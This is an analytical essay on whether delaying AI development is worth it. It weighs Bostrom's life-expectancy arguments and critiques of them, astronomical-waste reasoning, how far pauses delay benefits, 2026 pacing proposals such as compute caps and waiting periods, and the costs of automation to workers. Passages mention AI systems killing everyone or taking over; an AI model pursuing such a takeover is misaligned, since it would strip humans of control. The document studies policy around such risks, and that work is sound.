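Bostrom rejects the idea that people have a weaker claim just because they have already lived longer. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease and will both die at 30. There is only one dose of a treatment that would let either of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years so far.

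Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans, which are equal in this example. In rich countries, people who are now about 80 have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people will benefit from more decades of medical progress. This again favours speed. In poor countries, many infants die, and he isn't sure which age group is worst off.

### The full cup

The argument for speed reverses if a human life is complete after about 70 years. On this view, dying at 40 is a misfortune, but living from 90 to 100 adds little.

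A strict version of this view would count only the years before 70, so a 75-year-old would neither gain from a longer life nor lose from a catastrophe. A 20-year-old has 50 of these years left and, at the death rates above, could expect to live about 47 of them without AI and 49 with it. The highest risk a 20-year-old should accept to launch AI now rather than never would fall from about 96% to about 5%. The young would also have priority over the old, who have already had their 70 years. Bostrom notes that AI might still make the years before 70 much better, which would raise the acceptable risk.

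He replies that people who hold the full-cup view confuse age with the things that now come with it. People in their eighties are often ill, lonely and in pain, so more years like that may seem worth little. AI might restore their health and keep their friends alive too. Even now, many very old people value their lives highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds said that if they had a year left to live, they would sacrifice no more than a month of it to be in excellent health. When researchers asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

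This is good evidence that extra years are worth a lot to the people who live them. It doesn't settle whether a 20-year-old has a stronger claim to reach 70 than an 80-year-old has to reach 90, which is a question of fairness. Some medical ethicists think the 20-year-old does, arguing that everyone deserves a normal lifespan before anyone gets more. But Bostrom observes that if living to 500 became normal, an 80-year-old would also be far short of a normal lifespan.

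### Is extinction worse than eight billion deaths?

The calculations so far count extinction only as eight billion individual deaths, but Jones acknowledges that many people think it is worse than that.

If human extinction is k times as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the risk cutoff is divided by k, and so is the break-even risk reduction when the risk is small. At k = 2, Jones's 29% cutoff falls to 14.5% and the baseline break-even reduction falls from 0.65 points to 0.33. At k = 10, they fall to 2.9% and 0.065 points.

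A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper proposed a thought experiment in which killing 97% of people would let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average person would have 42 years left instead of 40. In Bostrom's simplest model, this deal is exactly as good as launching an AI that has a 97% chance of killing everyone. A footnote in the paper allows for this comparison, since it says the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch.

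The commenter expected nearly everyone to find the deal horrible, and argued that anyone who cares at all about later generations should find the gamble even worse. The surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, but nobody could after extinction. Choosing the survivors at random, or sparing whole groups of family and friends together, would remove some objections to the deal but would not make it acceptable.

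Bostrom answered that the model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. The deal would also produce very unequal outcomes, even if everyone had the same chance of surviving.

The commenter replied that lower risks raise the same problem. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of it each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 32%. The commenter argued that killing 32% of people to benefit the rest would still be horrible.

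Bostrom is right that higher life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable. His distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing, because developers who knowingly launch a dangerous AI are doing more than letting technology advance. But the commenter's comparison is also incomplete, because some people die in the deal so that others can benefit, while everyone shares the same fate in the gamble. Someone who gives later generations no weight can therefore reject the deal and still accept the gamble.

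### Whether a view about the living should guide policy

Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out most of what living people care about. Many want humanity to continue after they die, but Bostrom's models include only the length and quality of their own lives. Häggström expects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000, and that most would find the question absurd.

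Häggström also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without people's informed consent. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. The ages in the table suggest that an early launch would struggle to win a majority even if people voted only in their own interest, since most people are young enough to wait.

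Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong in many ways. Häggström calls the paper's restriction to living people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions if anyone objects. In the forum discussion, Bostrom defended working out what a view implies without endorsing it, which is normal in philosophy. He has done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers.

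Another critic in that discussion argued that no government thinks this way. Officials plan to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years, and almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if all the people now alive lived happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones, and often leave future ones with debts. He thinks governments act more as if their aim were to help existing citizens than to give equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

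Both descriptions can be true, but the critic's point matters more here. Governments may care much less about future people than about present ones and still care whether humanity goes extinct. As a compromise, a third commenter suggested counting only living people but including their wish for humanity to survive. That would have the same effect as a k above 1.

Even a modest concern for future people changes the result. Suppose extinction would prevent ten times as many good lives as there are people now, or about 640 years of births at the present rate. If each of those lives counted as much as a living person's and lost nothing from a year's delay, the baseline break-even figure would fall from 0.65 points to 0.06.

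### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, begins with a seemingly overwhelming argument for speed. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10 trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, 10^23 people (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) could be alive at once. Assuming each person lives for a century, every year's delay in settling those stars would mean about 10^21 fewer lives, which is 16 trillion times the number of people who now die in a year. If people could live as simulations on computers, the loss would be far larger.

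But extinction would lose that many lives every year for as long as the civilisation could have lasted. If that is a billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify up to ten million years of delay, which is Bostrom's figure. For a utilitarian who counts all these lives equally, a year's delay therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk by one part in a billion, or 0.0000001 percentage points.

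Another way to estimate the loss is to count the galaxies that move permanently out of reach as space expands. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that each year humanity loses access to about three of the roughly 20 billion galaxies it could still reach. At that rate, about one part in five billion a year, losing 1% would take 50 million years. A forum commenter debating AI with Barnett put the yearly loss at one part in ten billion.

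Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, argues that the loss of three galaxies for each year of delay should be judged as a share of humanity's potential. That share is one part in five billion, so a year's delay in setting out is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.00000002 percentage points. The estimate depends on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, which most cosmologists expect but which isn't settled. Whether the share is one part in a billion or one part in ten billion doesn't matter for AI policy, since nobody could measure a change in risk that small.

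Future people can dominate the calculation even if humanity never leaves Earth. Suppose AI soon brings life to a level that holds until humanity ends on a fixed date. A year's delay then replaces one year at that level with one ordinary year. If an ordinary year is worth very little by comparison, the delay loses one year's share of the future's total value.

| How long humanity would last | Cut in risk that one year of delay must buy |
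|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 point |
| 1,000 years | 0.1 points |
| 10,000 years | 0.01 points |
| 1 million years | 0.0001 points |
| 1 billion years | 0.0000001 points |

If humanity lasts about another 150 years, the figure would be roughly the same as the baseline for people now alive. Anyone who expects humanity to last much longer, and who counts future people equally, should accept a year's delay for a smaller cut in risk.

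### If progress brings the end closer

The table assumes that the pace of progress doesn't affect when humanity ends. Ord examines this assumption in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). The timing of an asteroid strike or the death of the sun doesn't depend on progress. But if humanity eventually destroys itself with something it invents, faster progress will make the end come sooner.

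Suppose life is worth 1 this year, 2 next year and so on up to 100 in the hundredth year. If the end comes after 100 years regardless, a one-year delay adds a second year worth 1 and loses the year worth 100, so the total falls by 99, or about 2%. If the end comes only after the year worth 100, whenever that is, the delay adds a year worth 1 and loses nothing. Ord compares speeding up progress in that case to skipping an early song on an album, which brings the best songs sooner but leaves the listener with one fewer.

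Economists rarely notice this because their models usually have no end date, so there is always another year of progress to bring forward. Many also discount the future, which makes it worthwhile to reach good years sooner even if there will be fewer of them. Without claiming that progress is bad, Ord concludes that its value depends on what will eventually end humanity, a question economists hardly discuss.

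But in the example, delay loses 99 if the end date is fixed and gains only 1 if progress brings the end closer. Someone would have to be 99% sure that progress brings the end closer before delaying all progress became worthwhile for this reason alone. The loss is so much larger than the gain because life improves greatly over the century. If life hardly improved, delay would lose little.

Delaying AI also differs from delaying everything, because safety research, medicine and political institutions could keep improving while AI was delayed. Ord calls this *differential progress* and accepts that speeding up some kinds of progress while slowing others could greatly change how long humanity lasts. For AI, the effect on the probability of catastrophe matters far more than a uniform shift in the timetable. In the example, lowering the risk of early extinction by two percentage points would make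 up for the whole loss of 99.

### Barnett's case for setting the distant future aside

Barnett rejects the idea that effects over billions of years should decide AI policy. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 or 30 years, and nobody would start a devastating war because of benefits expected over the next billion years. Barnett therefore relies on the effects people can predict best, such as medical progress and higher incomes for people alive today.

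Barnett rejects a ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one percentage point because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At present death rates the number would be closer to 650 million, but the conclusion still holds if only people alive today count. If AI would stop ageing, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by roughly seven points to save as many of them as it let die. If future people count equally, a one-point cut would justify the delay as long as humanity had more than about a thousand years ahead of it.

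The comparison with housing is flawed because extinction is permanent, while the effects of a housing policy get mixed up with everything else that happens and may eventually disappear. A commenter under Barnett's post added that some distant outcomes are easier to predict than others. Someone watching chimpanzees five million years ago couldn't have foreseen much about the modern world, but might have guessed that the arrival of humans would be bad for the chimpanzees.

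Barnett's stronger argument is that AI systems that killed everyone could build a civilisation of their own. If it were worth 90% as much as one that included humans, extinction by AI would lose a tenth of the future's value instead of all of it. For a future of a billion years, the break-even figure would rise only from 0.0000001 points to 0.000001. For it to reach 0.65 points, the two civilisations would have to be equal in value to within about one part in 6.5 million. Barnett could still say that nobody knows which civilisation would be better, so the expected difference is zero.

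Barnett also asks for evidence that a delay would permanently change who controls the future. If AI systems will eventually take over anyway, a slowdown only postpones the takeover. People now alive would gain some years, but the distant future would be the same. This is a serious challenge to the calculations in this section, which assume that safety work permanently removes some of the risk.

Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, replies that long-run benefits and long-run costs must be counted alike. The case for speed often relies on people living for centuries, which is also a prediction about the distant future. Suppose we ignore everything more than 50 years from now. If AI stopped ageing today, an average person could expect to live 49 of those 50 years, and a year's delay would take away about 0.34 of them. The break-even figure is then 0.34/49, or 0.7 points, the same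 as when people live for 1,400 years. Ignoring the distant future therefore strengthens the case for speed only if we ignore the distant losses from extinction but still count the distant benefits of AI.

Few people seem willing to accept the ten-million-year pause that the impersonal view leads to. One forum commenter who takes several views into account would accept a year's delay to cut existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points, which matches the figure in the table for a humanity that lasts another thousand years. The same commenter thinks a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could halve the risk. If the risk is 20%, a five-year slowdown would lower it by an average of two percentage points a year, twenty times what the commenter requires. That would be enough for a typical 64-year-old whose only aim is to live longer, but an 80-year-old with the same aim would still prefer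 to launch now.

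## From a pause in development to a delay in benefits

An 80-year-old who would rather launch AI now is worried about waiting longer for its benefits. But governments and companies can directly slow only its development, and a one-year slowdown in development could delay the benefits by much less than a year, or in some cases by more than a year.

*Pass-through* is the delay in benefits reaching people, divided by the delay in development that caused it. If laboratories stop for 12 months and patients get new treatments 6 months later, pass-through is 0.5. The earlier calculations all measure the loss from a full year's delay in benefits. At a pass-through of 0.5, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.33 percentage points in the baseline, half the 0.65 required when benefits are delayed by a full year.

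Pass-through depends on two effects. Suppose a 12-month pause delays a better model by only 6 months, because researchers partly catch up afterwards. Patients might then benefit only 4 months later than they would have, because hospitals wouldn't have been ready to use the model right away. Pass-through is 6/12 × 4/6, or a third. Forecasters have modelled how much several slowdowns proposed or carried out in 2026 would delay better AI. Estimates of how much of that delay reaches patients and workers are mostly guesswork.

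### Six weeks in the laboratory

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as explaining that the delay, which no incident had prompted, would last at least six weeks, until January, and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it.

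Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the 42 days. The model probably understates the delay slightly. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and continued its research.

If AI would eventually prevent all of the roughly 173,000 deaths that occur each day, and its benefits also arrived 2 to 3 days later, the six-week delay would lead to between 350,000 and 520,000 more deaths. If the benefits arrived the full six weeks later, the total would be about 7 million. If AI would only halve death rates, as in the worked example, the first estimate falls to between 170,000 and 260,000.

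Even 520,000 deaths would be worth accepting to cut extinction risk by 0.006 percentage points, or about one chance in 16,000. Anthropic also gets six weeks of extra safety work in exchange for those two or three days. I don't know whether better security at one company would lower the world's risk by that much, but such a small reduction seems plausible.

The 520,000 figure is an upper bound only if the delay is three days or less, and a median estimate leaves a substantial chance of a longer delay. Useful capabilities may also be delayed by a different amount than dangerous ones. A customer who needs that particular model waits the whole six weeks, while a patient whose drug is already in a trial doesn't wait at all. Many customers could switch to a competitor, since Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

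A company can also delay benefits without delaying development. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Users have to wait while the research continues. Pass-through, the delay in benefits divided by the delay in development, has no meaningful value in this case because the delay in development is zero.

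### A short wait that repeats

Amodei also wants a legal limit on how quickly AI can help build its successors. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could get longer over time.

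These waits have a much larger effect than the pretraining delay. Lifland expects the 60-to-90-day wait to postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and the 14-day wait to postpone it by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, more than twice the wait in both cases.

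The delay can exceed the wait because the wait applies to every new model, so researchers are always working with slightly older AI. If better models doubled the speed of research every two months, researchers using a two-month-old model would work at half the speed they could have reached. If models improved slowly, the old one would be nearly as good and the wait would hardly matter. By Lifland's figures, the 60 to 90 days would postpone AI that matches the best human AI researchers by only about two months, because research will have sped up less by then.

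But the total delay is less than the sum of the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six full waits would come to 84 days, more than twice the 37 in the model. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They add that four months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing.

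This rule restricts only the use of new models in AI research, so the public needn't wait for them. A company could sell a model to hospitals while its own researchers were still using the previous one. The benefits of that model would arrive on time, and the delay would affect only later models.

### Moving computing power to customers

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four ways for the US government to slow development:

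- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research.
- A rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research.
- A limit on the risk each company may create, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

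Some progress would continue even under the full pause. The group warns that companies could generate training data in advance and store it, and that people would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Cheaper models would help customers immediately, and the stored data would help companies catch up once the pause ended.

In November the group proposed a simpler limit, a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay rapid self-improvement by about a year. The group's elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap with a rule on older models, because the cap slows progress immediately and the rule has more effect later.

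| Slowdown | Delay to more capable AI | Additional deaths, at most | Cut in risk that would justify them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | 350,000 to 520,000 | 0.004 to 0.006 points |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks to 37 days | 5 to 6 million | 0.06 to 0.08 points |
| 60 to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 18 to 26 million | 0.22 to 0.32 points |
| 15% cap | About a year | 63 million | 0.77 points |

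The table assumes that AI would prevent every death and that its benefits would be delayed by as long as its capabilities. It leaves out economic growth. It also doesn't account for how companies would use the computing power they no longer use for development, which could make a large difference. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, a company uses 64% of its computing power to improve its models and 19% to serve customers. Limiting the share for improving models to about 20% lets the share for serving customers rise to 51%.

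Customers would then have 2.7 times as much computing power. The value of a service probably rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. If it rises with the square root, as Gan assumes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, customers would get about 64% more value from the same models. Pass-through would then be negative for anything that existing models can do, because people would get the benefit sooner. But this works only if a shortage of computing power limits use. A hospital that doesn't trust AI, for example, won't adopt it just because it has become cheaper.

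### How a late starter catches up

Gan models how growing computing power affects a pause. In the model, a leading laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for *capability research*, which makes models stronger, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

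Now suppose the laboratory does only safety research for a year, during which its computing power quadruples. The amount it would have first used for capability research is then only an eighth of the total. Gan calls repeating the original path in this way a replay. The table sets the laboratory's starting computing power to 100.

| Month | Total computing power | Capability research, on time | Capability research, a year late |
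|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 400 | 200 | 50 |
| 18 | 800 | 400 | 100 |
| 24 | 1,600 | Finished | 200 |
| 30 | 3,200 | Finished | 400 |

The late laboratory does the same research with the same quality of AI, so it reaches every milestone exactly 12 months late. It needs only 12.5% of its computing power for this research and can divide the rest between safety research and serving customers.

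If it goes back to using half of its computing power for capability research, it makes up some of the lost time. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. On that assumption, a 12-month halt at the start delays the final milestone by only 5.2 months. By the same formula, a halt that begins in month 10 delays it by about 8.5 months, since less time is left for catching up. A complete six-week halt at the start delays it by about 15 days, which is still several times the effect of postponing one training run.

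A laboratory that catches up after a pause delays the benefits less, but it hurries through the most dangerous stage. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months when development runs at full speed. Gan finds that an early pause still lowers the total risk if the danger of each advance doesn't depend on how fast it happens. If faster advances are more dangerous, the rush at the end could cancel some of that reduction.

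### What customers give up

Gan looks for plans that delay no milestone by more than 12 months and never let the risk of catastrophe exceed about 5% a month. The main plan is a year of safety research followed by the replay, with all the spare computing power also going to safety. It meets both limits even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. At that level, the risk over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario.

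Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all the value of the first two years' services but only 13% of the value over five years, because AI and computing power improve so quickly that the later years are worth far more. A regulator who was sure that safety research was at least as productive as the scenario assumes could instead have the laboratory spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then give customers 39% of its computing power. Customers would then lose about half of the first two years' value but only 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk would again be 8%.

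The five-year losses look small partly because AI in Gan's model stops improving once it beats top experts, so customers of the late laboratory have caught up completely by month 30. If AI kept improving, they could stay behind for much longer. The losses also depend on how long development takes. If it took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, customers would go without service for 48 months and lose 43% of the five-year value under the main plan.

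The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 18 months, the 75% risk and the view that government limits on risk could lower it to about 40%. Gan added the assumption that those limits would work like a 12-month pause at the start. The group offered its figures as an example and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, lowering the monthly limit on risk in the same proportion. Safety research therefore had to be just as productive as before to keep both promises.

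### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

Slow adoption alone doesn't reduce pass-through, for the same reason that it doesn't reduce the number of deaths from a delay.

A pause in AI development delays benefits less when discoveries are already queuing to be tested. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and AI already proposes 300. If the next model comes six months late, hospitals will still test 100 drugs a year. Patients lose only what the new model would have added by improving the choice of drugs or shortening the trials. Drug trials already take most of a decade, so a faster supply of candidates could easily produce a queue like this.

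The same could happen with software. If AI let programmers write twice as much code but their colleagues could review no more than they do now, the extra code would pile up and no more code would reach the public.

How much people lose from a pause then depends on how long code review limits software releases. If firms soon learn to review code faster, the delay in benefits may be just as long as the delay in AI. If review keeps limiting releases, a better coding model adds little to what people can use, so they lose little by getting it later.

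In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) thinks that much of the disagreement about AI risk stems from different views about how long AI's capabilities will take to change the world. Many people who worry little about extinction expect AI to match human experts soon but to transform the physical world slowly. As a test, Cotra supposes that AI could do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in one calendar year.

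If AI would double a field's rate of progress, delaying AI by a year sets the field back by only six months, because people go on making ordinary progress in the meantime. If AI would speed up the field tenfold, the same delay sets it back by almost eleven months. People who expect slow change in the physical world therefore have less reason to fear a pause, though many of them oppose one.

The same reasoning applies to death rates. On the middle path described earlier, a year's delay in AI leads to about 26 million more deaths. If a 12-month halt delayed AI by only 5.2 months, as in Gan's model, the figure would be about 11 million. The halt would then have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.14 percentage points to break even, compared with 0.77 if AI prevented every death and arrived a full year late.

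### Pauses that last longer than planned

Some rules don't fix the length of the delay. Amodei's waiting period could extend well beyond 90 days if the agency in charge thought it necessary. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position. He is more open to adjusting the speed of development as risks change, but complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

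A limit on risk is the least predictable option, because the laboratory can't advance until it has learned enough to stay below the limit. Gan sets the limit so that development finishes a year late if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If the research is half as productive, the delay grows to 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, to 52 months. At the baseline rate of 0.65 percentage points a year, and with full pass-through, a 52-month delay would have to cut the risk by about 2.8 percentage points to be worthwhile.

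If capability research gets a fixed share of computing power, the date when development finishes is predictable, but the risk still depends on how well safety research goes. In Gan's scenario, cutting capability research from 50% of computing power to 7.7% extends development from 18 months to 30, regardless of progress in safety research. If safety research achieves nothing, the slower path raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with dangerous models for longer without learning anything that reduces the danger.

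## What a fast transition costs workers

Slowing AI development might help workers even if it did nothing for safety, because they would have more time to adjust. *Transition costs* are losses caused by the speed of a change, such as layoffs that employers could have avoided by waiting for workers to retire. Any reduction in these costs offsets part of the cost of delay.

### Five years or thirty

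Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers spread evenly over a 40-year career, so 25 retire each year. AI takes over the work at a steady pace. Employers stop hiring and, when retirements don't shrink the workforce fast enough, lay off the youngest workers first.

| Time AI takes to replace everyone | Workers who retire | Workers who lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 125 | 875 |
| 10 years | 250 | 750 |
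| 20 years | 500 | 500 |
| 30 years | 750 | 250 |
| 40 years | 1,000 | 0 |

The same machines end up doing the same work in every row. Some workers would also leave for other jobs. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) estimates that about 2.7% of workers a year left the routine American jobs that machines took over after 1985. In the ten-year case, that rate would spare about another 100 people a layoff. Three economists point out in a VoxEU article that many earlier changes were slow enough for older workers to keep their jobs while their children chose different ones.

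Postponing the change prevents far fewer job losses than spreading it over more years. If the five-year takeover starts a year late and nobody prepares, 875 people still lose their jobs. If employers use the extra year to stop hiring, the number falls to 850. Workers could also use the year to save money or learn another trade, but only if they know what is coming.

Speed also affects how many people are looking for work at once. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares economies that automate the same share of jobs, i, along an S-shaped path at different speeds, κ. At the steepest point of the path, workers lose their jobs at a yearly rate of i × κ/4. If AI replaces 20% of all workers, this peak rate is 0.7% of the workforce a year when the middle four fifths of the change takes 30 years, and 4.4% when it takes five.

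In Levy Yeyati's model, a crowded retraining system makes some people give up and leave the workforce for good. In one illustration, a fast transition leaves non-routine employment eight percentage points lower in the long run than a slow one does. Wages for those who remain are about five points higher because fewer people compete for the work, so wage statistics alone would make the fast transition look better. The size of the effect is a guess, because the model leaves out most of the wage gains that higher productivity would bring, and nobody has measured how readily crowding makes people give up.

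### What losing a job costs

In 2011, the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used US social security records to estimate how much men with steady jobs lost in earnings after mass layoffs. The average loss was 1.4 years of previous earnings when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. Both figures cover the 20 years after the layoff and discount the later losses.

The doubling is the best evidence that speed matters, because it suggests that a layoff does more harm when many other people are also looking for work. But recessions caused the high unemployment in those years, whereas a fast AI transition might happen during a boom, with strong demand for work that machines can't yet do.

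Job loss can also shorten lives. In 2009, Daniel Sullivan and von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after a layoff, and still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years sooner. If we value a year of life at six consumption-years and apply a 1% discount rate because the lost years are decades away, the loss is about 4 to 6 consumption-years. Even the lower figure is more than the 2.8 years of earnings that men lost when unemployment was high. The Pennsylvania workers lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, when the state's heavy industry was collapsing, so the estimated loss may be too high for an office worker today.

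The damage can spread through a whole region. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that competition from Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007, and that the most exposed areas had higher unemployment and lower wages. A later study, which Lehr and Restrepo use in their estimates, followed individual workers and found that those in exposed industries lost an average of half a year's earnings between 1992 and 2007. This is less than Davis and von Wachter's figure, partly because it includes people who kept their jobs.

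Automation can also reduce people's pay without a layoff. By 2007, the wages of Americans who had held routine jobs in 1985 were 16% lower than those of similar workers in other occupations, and most of that loss would not show up in a count of layoffs.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI's effects on employment are visible but still small compared with these precedents. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, with AI given as a main reason in over half the cases. For comparison, US employers lay off or dismiss about 20 million people in an ordinary year. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. But companies have a reason to blame AI for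 layoffs, since it sounds better to investors than weak sales.

By one widely quoted estimate, 80% of American workers do some tasks that language models could affect. That includes people for whom only a small part of the work would change, so it doesn't mean that 80% of jobs will disappear.

The early harm seems to fall mostly on people starting their careers. Layoff figures don't show this because they leave out graduates who were never hired. In the example above, employers protect older workers by not hiring younger ones. That works well if young people can choose another occupation, but badly if AI is closing entry-level jobs in most of the others too.

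New kinds of work have usually replaced the old, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that over the past four decades displacement has intensified and new work hasn't always kept up. Amodei expects AI to create many opportunities, and mentions teams of a few people that already run businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Because such businesses employ so few people, AI would have to create many more of them, or jobs of other kinds, to make up for large layoffs elsewhere.

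### How far economists would slow automation

Three models of earlier waves of automation all recommend slowing it for a while, for different reasons.

Lehr and Restrepo support a temporary tax on machines that replace workers, because workers take time to change jobs. When a machine can do a job, the wage for that job falls towards the cost of the machine, and workers stay on low pay until they find other work. Everyone else gains because goods become cheaper to make. The tax keeps wages in the affected jobs higher while workers leave, and it fades as fewer of them remain. If workers can save, the best policy is to block the technology completely for four to five years, so that people can build up savings and start changing jobs before it arrives.

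*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) adds that workers who lose their jobs often can't borrow. Suppose a worker with average consumption loses two years' income in total. If she can spread the loss over 20 years, she lives on 90% of her usual income and, at a curvature of 2, loses wellbeing worth 2.2 consumption-years. If she can't borrow and has to live on half her income for four years, she loses 4. Firms ignore this difference when they decide how fast to automate. The paper therefore finds that the market automates too quickly even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality.

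The third model comes from *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017) by Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, who also wrote the VoxEU article. It assumes that people choose an occupation when young and can't change it later. A robot tax supports the wages of older routine workers until they retire, then falls to zero so that younger people have a full incentive to choose work that robots can't do.

| Model | Recommended slowdown | Affected workers | Other workers | Overall |
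|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Tax of 7% to 16% at first, then falling | Gain 2 to 4 points | Lose 1 to 2 points | Not given |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Tax of 5% to 7%; half the change takes 22 years, not 16 | Gain 0.80% | Lose 0.19% | Gain 0.20% |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Tax of 5.1%, 2.2% and 0.6% in successive decades | Gain up to 2.2% | Lose up to about 2% | Gain 0.21% |

The gains are percentages of lifetime consumption. With ordinary growth and a curvature of 2, a permanent 0.2% rise in consumption is worth about 0.05 consumption-years, or 18 days of consumption, per person. Even the 0.2% estimate is fragile, since Beraja and Zorzi put the overall gain at 4% in a 2022 draft, twenty times their published figure.

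These gains could be larger with AI, because all three models use the speed of automation in recent decades and AI could be faster. Beraja and Zorzi found in trial runs that slowing automation helps more when the wage gap between affected and unaffected workers opens faster. But very fast progress can also weaken the case for holding machines back. When Rebelo and colleagues let robots become cheaper as quickly as computers did between 1995 and 2015, the best tax on robots rose only to 5.7% in the first decade and fell to 0.2% in the second, because by then robots were so cheap that keeping people in routine jobs wasted a great deal of output.

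These results support slowing the use of machines, but not their invention. Lehr and Restrepo tested both. When they made the technology improve 50% more slowly, with no tax, overall welfare fell by 0.42%. A small tax on machines discourages only the uses that were barely worthwhile, and it raises money the government can give back to people. Slower invention makes every use more expensive and raises no money. With the best tax already in place, faster invention always increased welfare.

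A frontier pause is a poor way to protect jobs because it stops new models but leaves companies free to replace workers with existing ones. If developers also move computing power from research to customers, as some proposals would require, automation by existing models could speed up.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give a different reason to tax automation. Suppose an AI system costing $30 replaces a worker paid $100, so the firm saves $70. New work or benefits replace $30 of the worker's income, and the worker would have spent half of the $70 in lost income on the industry's products. The industry loses $35 in sales, but 100 equal firms share that loss, so the firm that automated loses only 35 cents. Every firm therefore automates more than would be best for all of them, about twice as much with these numbers. A tax equal to the lost sales would correct this.

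The argument assumes that the $70 saved is not spent on the industry's products. In the basic model, the firms' owners buy none of them, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that relaxing this assumption shrinks the problem without removing it. Governments and central banks can also support spending when it falls across the economy. The model shows that firms automate too much, but because they choose only once, it can't show that they automate too soon. It therefore gives no reason to think that a year's delay would help.

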